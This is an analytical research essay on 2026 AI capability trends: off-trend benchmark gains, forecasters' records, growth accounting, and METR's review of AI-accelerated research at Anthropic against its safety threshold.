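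The disagreement arose partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners received a stronger version in April. Scores on several of the first tests were already near the maximum, so those tests couldn't measure how much better the April version was. On a difficult simulated network from the UK's AI Security Institute, no model had succeeded when *How good is Mythos?* appeared, but the April version later succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI left this result out because the index needed an average score. The later estimate is therefore better for the released model, though its wide interval still includes a lead of only three months.

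Most benchmarks in the cyber index measure exploit development, the skill of turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The evidence for a jump in finding flaws is weaker, because no public, unsaturated benchmark existed for it. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, so the rise may partly reflect more searching.

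The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, received one real but minor finding and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Their lead maintainer saw no sign that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably comes more from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

A model can improve a lot on the cyber index while improving only a little on the general index, the ECI. Epoch AI explains that many of the tests in the cyber index are not part of the ECI, and that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field.

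The effective number of domains roughly measures how concentrated the lead was. With leads of 3 months for programming, 1.2 for academic questions, 0 for computer use and 7 for cybersecurity, it is 2.1 out of a possible 4. With the lower cybersecurity estimate of 0.75 months, it is 2.2. These figures come from different methods and have wide errors, but on either estimate the gain above trend was concentrated in about two of the four domains.

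### GPT-6 Astra's records

OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the best results in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. The model's two most striking scores were on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath.

The ARC-AGI-3 result depends on the harness, the software that presents the puzzles to the model and manages what it can remember. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, and 99.9% on a second harness with memory features designed by OpenAI. Both results date from the same day, so the gap reflects how much the harness helps rather than progress over time. Earlier models' scores on the standard harness can be compared only with the 62.7% score.

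On FrontierMath, Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI rounds to 98%. Other models had come close in the preceding months, so this advance in research mathematics was less sudden than it appears. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives 88% for Fable 5 and about 75% for GPT-5.5 on the corrected version of the same problems. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*, a page that compares several models, lists 59% for OpenAI's model of March 2026. The odds of a correct answer show the pace of improvement better than the percentages, which have little room left to rise.

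| Model | Release | Score | Odds of a correct answer | Growth in odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 series | March 2026 | 59% | 1.4 | |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 75% | 3.0 | 1.6 times |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 88% | 7.3 | 1.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% | 41 | 1.8 times |

By this measure, Astra continued the earlier pace almost exactly. The last figure is sensitive to a single answer, because 97.6% corresponds to one mistake in 41 problems, and a second mistake would have roughly halved Astra's odds. Even at face value, the score is not evidence of a sharp break from the previous six months.

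The broader measure gives a similar result. Epoch AI gave Astra a public ECI score of 167. A line fitted to the scores of the 13 record-setting reasoning models up to Fable 5 rises by 14.2 points a year and predicts 165.3, plus or minus 3.0, for Astra's release date. Astra was therefore about 1.7 points, or a month and a half, ahead of the trend, which is well within the margin of error. Its true lead could be larger, because it scores near the maximum on some tests, and those tests can't show much further improvement.

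The trend alone would produce records in many domains. Astra scored 4.5 points more than Fable 5, and nearly three months of ordinary progress account for 3.3 of those points. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, a 4.5-point gain multiplies the odds of success by about 2.5, which raises a score of 50% to 71%. If the gain is even across domains, Astra sets a record on every unsaturated test.

Simultaneous records and an off-trend gain are therefore different findings. A model sets a record by beating the previous best score, even by a small margin or after a long wait. An off-trend gain requires a score well above what the trend predicted for that date. Mythos Preview was far above Anthropic's own trend but trailed GPT-5.5 on some tests. Astra set records in many domains but stayed close to the existing rate of improvement.

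Astra's lead is less clear on a second composite index. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, scored Astra at 53 on its Intelligence Index, 6 points above OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, but level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

### Releases after Astra

OpenAI has since replaced the model with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. That page now gives the original Astra 57 points instead of 53. Such revisions make it unsafe to compare scores from different editions of an index. The public ECI has the same problem. Its best score has risen to 173, but Epoch AI also raised the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by about a point each when it refitted the index.

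If the refit added a point to the newest scores as well, the comparable figure is about 172. The line through Fable 5 does not reach that level until February 2027. A model that reached it before December 2026 would be above the 95% range, so the newest releases may pass the test that Astra did not. Confirming this would require refitting the line with every score from one edition.

Anthropic's own trend also seems to have stayed above its old rate. In its October 2026 assessment of the company's AI research, METR used a higher AECI trend than the one in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. In its summary of the assessment, Globaia attributes the difference mainly to newer models that Anthropic had not released. Infobae reported that METR's investigation found a speed-up of 1.9 times since October 2025. That figure covers about a year of models, so it is better evidence of sustained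 acceleration at Anthropic than any slope ratio that depends on Mythos Preview alone, but outsiders can't check the unreleased models' scores on internal benchmarks.

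## How forecasts compared with results across domains

A trend test compares a new model with earlier models, while a forecasting record compares it with what people expected. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gave an early reason to expect surprises even when progress is steady. Average performance over many tasks tends to improve steadily with scale, but a single ability can appear abruptly, as three-digit addition did in GPT-3. The paper compares this to how daily weather varies more than seasonal averages.

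Ganguli and colleagues also pointed out that people can give these models almost any input, so an ability may stay unknown until someone happens to try an input that reveals it. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that the right inputs would get it to discuss any topic.

### A surprise without a break, and a break without a surprise

Surprise is the gap between a result and a forecast recorded before it. It can occur even when progress is on trend, as it did on the hacking-competition benchmark Cybench. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, when the best Cybench score was 35%. The median forecast was 62%, but the best score at the end of the year was 82%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters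 predict 2025 AI progress*.

The odds of success rose that year by a factor of 8.5 on Cybench and 8.2 on OSWorld, the test of computer use, so cybersecurity did not improve much faster than computer use. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, a year of progress at the ECI's usual 14 points would multiply the odds by about 16. The Cybench forecast implied only a threefold rise, which was too low. Epoch AI thinks some respondents failed to extrapolate earlier scores, and others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test. This comparison is indirect because it uses other tests instead of a trend fitted to Cybench.

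A break in trend also need not surprise people who predicted it. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described AI systems speeding up the research that produces their successors. The roughly twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic may be such a break. Globaia adds that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. If the speed-up is real, it departs from the trend, but readers who believed *AI 2027* expected something like it.

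### What forecasters got right and wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews a 2022 tournament. The 169 participants were experts in the subjects covered and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). The table shows the probabilities they gave to four AI results that later occurred.

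| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four, but they were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extrapolated the current trend. Many of those questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events, so the result does not show that the rule would have worked for AI.

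Respondents to the AI Digest survey did better on benchmarks.

| Test | Best score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

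A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts. Forecasts were almost exactly right for research and mathematics, too low for cybersecurity and computer use, and too high for software repair. Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10% of the software repair questions were flawed, so it doubted that flaws explained the miss. But OpenAI's audit found more flaws than that, so a model that solved every sound problem and no flawed one might still have scored below 88%.

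The mathematics forecast was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median forecast made after it was around 10% above.

The same forecasters were less accurate about the consequences of progress. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

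More recent panels have again underestimated progress in coding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey conducted from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 had reached 33%.

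The apparent four years of progress in weeks comes from a test with only 15 hard problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the post. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had solved at most one each and three in total. With so few problems, the 95% range for GPT-5.2's underlying success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. The forecast was too low for this question, but the size of the error is weak evidence of how much better the model was.

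Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast a broader measure, the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Naam gives about 4 hours for the same model, which would exceed all three medians.

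A rise from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours at the end of December means doubling about every seven months. That was METR's original estimate, but by 2026 horizons were doubling about every four months. A model that reached 6 hours in December would be on the faster trend and well above every group's median forecast. The median expert also expected the 80% horizon to reach 8 hours in 2030. Even at the seven-month pace, it would pass 8 hours in 2027, so that forecast implies a marked slowdown.

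Forecasts can also be too high. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the group's own scenario. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The grade depends on the method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, though seven of the 15 predictions are about compute. Progress in the 80% time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory in the group's model, but 0.66 times as fast as the line on its published graph, which contained an error.

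The group has since moved its forecasts earlier. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI so useful that a company would rather lose its software engineers than the AI from late 2029 to mid-2028. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, recorded new forecasts on 14 January 2026. Within about a month, Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) described her software forecasts as "much too conservative".

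### Why several misses may be one error

If a general factor drives much of the variation in scores, someone who underestimates it will be too low on mathematics, coding and cybersecurity together. The forecast error e in domain i can be written as

$$e_i = b_i\,g + u_i$$

Here g is the error about general progress, b is how strongly the domain depends on general progress, and u is the error specific to the domain. Five misses caused mainly by g are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. When every pair of n errors has correlation r and all are equally variable, their average is as precise as the average of

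$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent errors. For five domains with a correlation of 0.6, that is about 1.5.

Multiplying the four probabilities that superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament yields about 1 in 32,000, but this assumes the results were independent. If the least likely result guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four could have been as high as 2.3%, the probability of that result alone. The true dependence lies between these extremes, so the results are evidence that superforecasters misjudged AI, but much weaker evidence than 1 in 32,000 suggests.

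Fast general progress can raise scores in many domains at once, so a forecaster should account for it when estimating the chance of unusually high scores in all of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that general progress is fast, in which case each of five domains has a 40% chance of an unusually high score. Otherwise each has a 2.5% chance. Each domain then has a 10% chance overall. If the domains are otherwise independent, the chance of unusually high scores in all five is about 0.2%, not the 0.001% that comes from multiplying the five 10% chances together.

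| Forecast | Each domain | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| Shared uncertainty about general progress | 10% | 28% | 0.2% |
| Independent errors, separate forecasts widened | 20% | 67% | 0.03% |

Simulating many possible years is better than widening the separate forecasts, which makes isolated surprises too common and still leaves the chance of surprises in every domain at once too low. In each simulated year, the forecaster draws a rate of general progress, calculates each domain's score from that rate, and adds a separate random error to each score. The separate ranges can stay the same, while the joint forecast gives more weight to years in which all the scores are high or all are low.

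The AI Digest results suggest that domain-specific errors also matter. Results in cybersecurity and computer use were above the median forecasts, but software repair was below. A shared error would have put all these results on the same side of the forecasts, unless the domains respond to general progress in opposite directions. Epoch AI suggests that all five tests may capture a common capability factor, so the median forecaster may have judged general progress about right that year.

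Forecast errors are correlated across people as well as across domains. On each benchmark, between 70% and 87% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the result, which is close to the intended 80%. But the 130 ranges for Cybench all concern one outcome, so they are only one test of the group's calibration. A median also hides disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A range based only on the spread of best guesses would leave out that individual uncertainty.

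Repeated surprises are stronger evidence than a single surprise, even within the same domain. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a researcher who found both Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 more capable than he had expected. He treated that as fairly weak evidence, because some models are bound to be large improvements. He changed his forecasts more when Opus 4.6 exceeded his already raised expectations.

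### Benchmark forecasts and real research work

An accurate forecast of a benchmark score can still mislead people about the work the benchmark represents. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters agreed that scores above human level on RE-Bench would give them little evidence about whether AI was speeding up research. The best score passed human level in 2025.

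Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is already large in OpenAI's and Google's internal records and is growing. He finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks that models complete at 80% success (the 80% horizon) by more than a hundred times. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or METR's trend predicted. The claim about growth matters more, because seven doublings would close a hundredfold gap.

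How fast real-world horizons grew depends heavily on the success rate used to define the horizon. The estimates here come from fitting the kind of curve METR uses to OpenAI's March and October success rates on two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

| Required success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
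| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, growth on real work was only a little slower than the benchmark trend. At 80%, it was far slower, as Naam says. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The estimates are rough because each curve is based on two points and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. They still suggest that Naam's conclusion holds for work that someone wants to hand over without checking, but not for work where a 50% chance of success is useful.

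OpenAI's general capability index did not slow in the same way. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI had risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. If each 5-point gain corresponds to a doubling of time horizons, they would double in under four months at that rate.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated as the models improved, which complicates the comparison. If researchers began delegating harder tasks of the same length, the records understate progress, and if they learned which tasks agents handle well, the records overstate it. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Google published data for only one period, so its growth rate is unknown.

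Success also depends on the type of work. OpenAI reports 79% success at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (TechRadar, 2026) gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A single time horizon does not show these differences. Success rates can also make agents look more independent than they are when humans have helped. OpenAI found earlier in the year that over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

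Critics have long objected to extrapolating METR's trend. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, compares it to assuming that a baby who doubles in weight in four months will keep doubling until college. The benchmark trend has so far held up better than some critics expected. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, which attacked such extrapolation, now includes a concession added in 2026: "It looks like I was wrong!" That concession doesn't affect Naam's claim, since he accepts that the charts may be right about benchmarks. A company could test his claim directly by giving each new model the same real research tasks, including ones that are hard to check, and recording how often it succeeds without help.

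## Separating compute from other causes of faster progress

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. A developer can speed up progress by training with more compute, by finding better methods, or by using its own AI systems to find better methods sooner. All three raise benchmark scores, so the scores alone can't separate them, but a simple formula shows how large each cause would have to be to explain the speedup.

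### A simple growth account

The formula assumes that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute (training compute times efficiency). The gain in a year is then

$$\Delta C = k\,(\log_{10} a + \log_{10} e)$$

Here a is the factor by which training compute grows in the year, e is the factor by which efficiency grows, and k is the number of points a model gains when effective compute rises tenfold.

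If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold and its base-10 logarithm rises by 1.18. The public ECI rises about 14 points a year, so k, the number of points gained per tenfold increase in effective compute, is about 11.9. Doubling the ECI's pace would require doubling the yearly rise in the logarithm, so effective compute would have to grow 225-fold (15²) a year. If compute still grew fivefold, efficiency would have to grow 45-fold.

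| What changes | Compute growth | Efficiency growth | Points per tenfold rise (k) | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5× | 3× | 11.9 | 14 |
| Compute only | 75× | 3× | 11.9 | 28 |
| Efficiency only | 5× | 45× | 11.9 | 28 |
| The constant only | 5× | 3× | 23.8 | 28 |

If efficiency improved 45-fold in a year, a developer could match this year's $450 million training run for $10 million next year. Researchers would have to improve efficiency about 3.5 times as fast as before, because the logarithm of 45 is about 3.5 times the logarithm of 3. Doubling their speed would not be enough, since more than half of the growth in this example comes from compute, which keeps growing at the same rate.

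METR's researchers started from similar reasoning. In their report, available in German as uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, they write that a marked acceleration would be surprising because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute. Other inputs would probably have to increase a great deal to produce one.

The 45-fold figure assumes that k stays fixed, and there is evidence that it doesn't. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, but that models without long reasoning have risen only 6. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year for both groups, k would be 11.9 for the frontier and 5.1 for the others. Developers probably put less money and effort into models without long reasoning, so a difference in k may explain only part of the gap in yearly gains.

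The formula also treats all training compute as one quantity. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning, then multiplies pretraining compute by 5 and reinforcement learning compute by 50 each year.

| | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| After one year | 500 | 50 | 550 | 5.4× |
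| After two years | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 9.1× |

In the first year, total compute grows barely faster than usual. If the extra reinforcement learning makes the model much better, an analyst who sees only total compute will attribute the improvement to better methods. By the end of the second year, reinforcement learning uses half of all compute and can't keep growing much faster than the total. A developer's progress can therefore speed up for a year or two, without faster growth in total compute or any help from AI, and then slow down again.

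### Why Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's trend

Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend on the AECI, the company's version of the index. Anthropic attributed the gain to advances by its human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and the writer Benjamin Todd thought a larger model or training run was a more likely cause. Others suspected that Claude was already speeding up the research behind its successors.

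Anthropic's trend rose 13.6 points a year, so k is about 11.6, assuming the same growth in inputs as before. A lead of 5.8 points corresponds to about 3.2 times the effective compute expected from the trend. One unusually large training run could account for that. Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as Anthropic's previous flagship, which suggests a much larger model, though companies also set prices for other reasons. If training compute had risen fivefold in the two months since that flagship's release, when the trend would have added only about 30%, the formula would give a lead of 6.7 points.

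A better training method worth a factor of 3.2 would have produced the same score. Outsiders can't tell whether the gain came from a better method or a larger model without knowing how much compute Anthropic used. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed on the old trend, which is some evidence that the gain came from size. A new method that worked on models of any size should have improved Opus 4.7 too, unless Anthropic had trained it too early to benefit.

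AI assistance was probably too small to explain the lead. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from shortly before the announcement, estimates that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times as fast by the time the essay was written. If AI had made all of Anthropic's research, not only engineering, 1.6 times as fast for six months, only the efficiency term would speed up. Overall progress would then be about 24% faster, which adds 1.7 points. Anthropic was already using an early version of Mythos Preview in February, so most of the help would have come too late to contribute to the model. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also doubts that AI help for researchers was enough to explain the model.

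A single larger training run brings some future progress forward, but the developer has to keep enlarging its runs at the new rate to sustain the faster pace. Developments after Mythos Preview are therefore better evidence of what caused the faster progress than the size of its lead is.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of the company's efficiency gains, training compute in each area, headcounts, internal surveys and forecasts for a future model. They also held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes much of the English text, including METR's statement that Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information it considered too sensitive.

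In the main measurement, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a passage saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025. METR also considered other evidence and judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR's team did not fully agree.

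Three unreleased models give stronger evidence of a sustained speed-up than the public data do. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and was otherwise unchanged, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

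METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute, but it had also been increasing its compute before October 2025. In the growth account, if compute still grows fivefold a year and k is unchanged, a pace 1.9 times the old one requires efficiency to grow by a factor of about 34 a year. The 95% interval for the pace corresponds to efficiency growth factors from 12 to nearly 400, so the efficiency estimate is much more uncertain than the pace estimate.

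METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research, but it considers this figure very uncertain. If progress rose from 15 to 30 points a year, AI would account for 12 of the extra 15 points. METR was told that AI helped mainly by assisting researchers rather than by doing research on its own. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

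Part of the argument for the 80% figure is that other causes don't fully explain the speed-up. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the report, Rodriguez says that more hiring, new data or one big discovery could have started the speed-up but can't explain why it lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better successors.) The speed-up also began around when Claude became able to write code for hours without help. This timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because reinforcement learning on long programming tasks would raise benchmark scores and make Claude more useful to researchers at the same time, even if their use of Claude had not yet improved any model.

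### How much AI speeds up research

Anthropic's staff report much larger effects than the benchmarks show. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, staff who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure they gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae notes that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and a speedup for one person does not mean an equal speedup for the company. In the growth account, research that was 12 times as fast would make overall progress 5.5 times as fast, far above anything METR found.

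Code output gives another estimate. Anthropic found that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from the same figure that AI had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with him.

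In the growth account, doubling research speed would raise the overall pace of progress by only about 40%. To double the pace without any other change, AI would have to make research about 3.5 times as fast. If METR is right that other causes supplied a fifth of the acceleration, AI would have to make research only about 2.3 times as fast, which is compatible with Kwa's estimate of more than 2. The agreement is encouraging but rough, because Kwa's estimate is for individual researchers, who may still have to wait for experiments to run.

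Self-reports from a wider group are lower. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects this is because they had in mind its earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's first checks of what respondents had produced suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

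### What the redactions leave open

Anthropic could redact anything in the report that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal. It adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it.

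Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

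The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known objection to the public evidence. Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, and he estimates that without this one-off jump Anthropic's progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. At 1.9 times an old rate of 15 points a year, Anthropic gained 28.5 points in a year. Subtracting Mythos Preview's 5.8-point lead leaves 22.7, or 1.5 times the old rate. Removing the jump is fair only if the earlier period had no comparable jumps, since those should be removed too.

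Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replied that the benchmark scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had left visible, and not the main reason for its conclusion. Rodriguez adds that the hidden evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. That may be right, but the reply doesn't help outsiders decide between 1.4 and 2. Rodriguez also reports that METR tried different statistical methods on the visible evidence, changed the benchmarks and left out certain models, and that almost every version still gave a figure near 2.

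METR says its estimate could be too high because the AECI consists mostly of tasks that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look fast by comparison. The estimate could also be too low, since some growth rates had recently risen further and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. For example, Rodriguez notes that mathematics scores have not risen much faster even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

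Records of real work would help, but Anthropic has not published any as detailed as OpenAI's, so Naam used little or no Anthropic data. He found much slower growth in OpenAI's records than on benchmarks, but this neither confirms nor refutes a speed-up at Anthropic.

### Whether each company sped up only once

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reads the same history company by company. On this view, each developer sped up once, when it greatly expanded reinforcement learning for reasoning, which OpenAI did in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic's recent acceleration would then have the same cause as OpenAI's earlier one, and AI assistance need not have caused much of it.

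OpenAI's history fits this reading well. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, its gains came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's speed-up also came too early for AI to have caused it. Popst, in a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that the general acceleration began at least 18 months before AI gave researchers useful help with coding. He suspects the acceleration is temporary and comes from companies rapidly expanding expensive methods from a very low starting point.

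Popst's timing argument works for the 2024 acceleration but not for METR's claim, which is about a separate acceleration at one company from October 2025. His point about low starting points applies to both. It also weakens METR's argument from persistence, because in the earlier example reinforcement learning compute took two years to grow from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute. A speed-up that has lasted one year could still come from a similar expansion.

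METR was in a good position to check this because it saw Anthropic's training compute in each area. Its conclusion largely rules out nostalgebraist's explanation if "training compute" includes reinforcement learning as a separate item, but not if METR meant only the total. Anthropic redacted the details that would show which METR meant.

OpenAI's recent pace is another reason to take the company-by-company reading seriously. OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily, so if using AI can double a company's rate of progress, OpenAI should have had a second speed-up by now. But OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the public frontier's 14 points a year. The comparison is rough because the two indexes may differ and OpenAI may have used AI less effectively than Anthropic did.

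METR compared Anthropic with its rivals and found a smaller acceleration, of about 1.4 times. It suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up, which is close to what nostalgebraist proposes, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, expected public data to cast doubt on METR's result, but Rodriguez reports that he ended up convinced.

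Under the company-by-company reading, progress could still stay above its old rate. Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as before. The public frontier has kept rising in a straight line for two years since. If Anthropic followed the same path, its progress would settle at a faster rate, whereas growing help from AI would make it accelerate again. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

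### Anthropic's twofold threshold

The cause of faster progress matters for forecasts and for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development and to have made its models much harder to steal.

Anthropic's published estimates approached the threshold during 2026. The company's February risk report included a case about automated research. METR (2026) reviewed that case in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and said the argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

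In its August risk report, Anthropic said its models had not reached the threshold and that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". According to Rodriguez, METR later calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Anthropic's statement was therefore true, but it gave readers little idea of how close the figure was to 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also read a private version of the August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration.

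In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 then gave 1.7 times, and METR's figure with the unreleased models was 1.9 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

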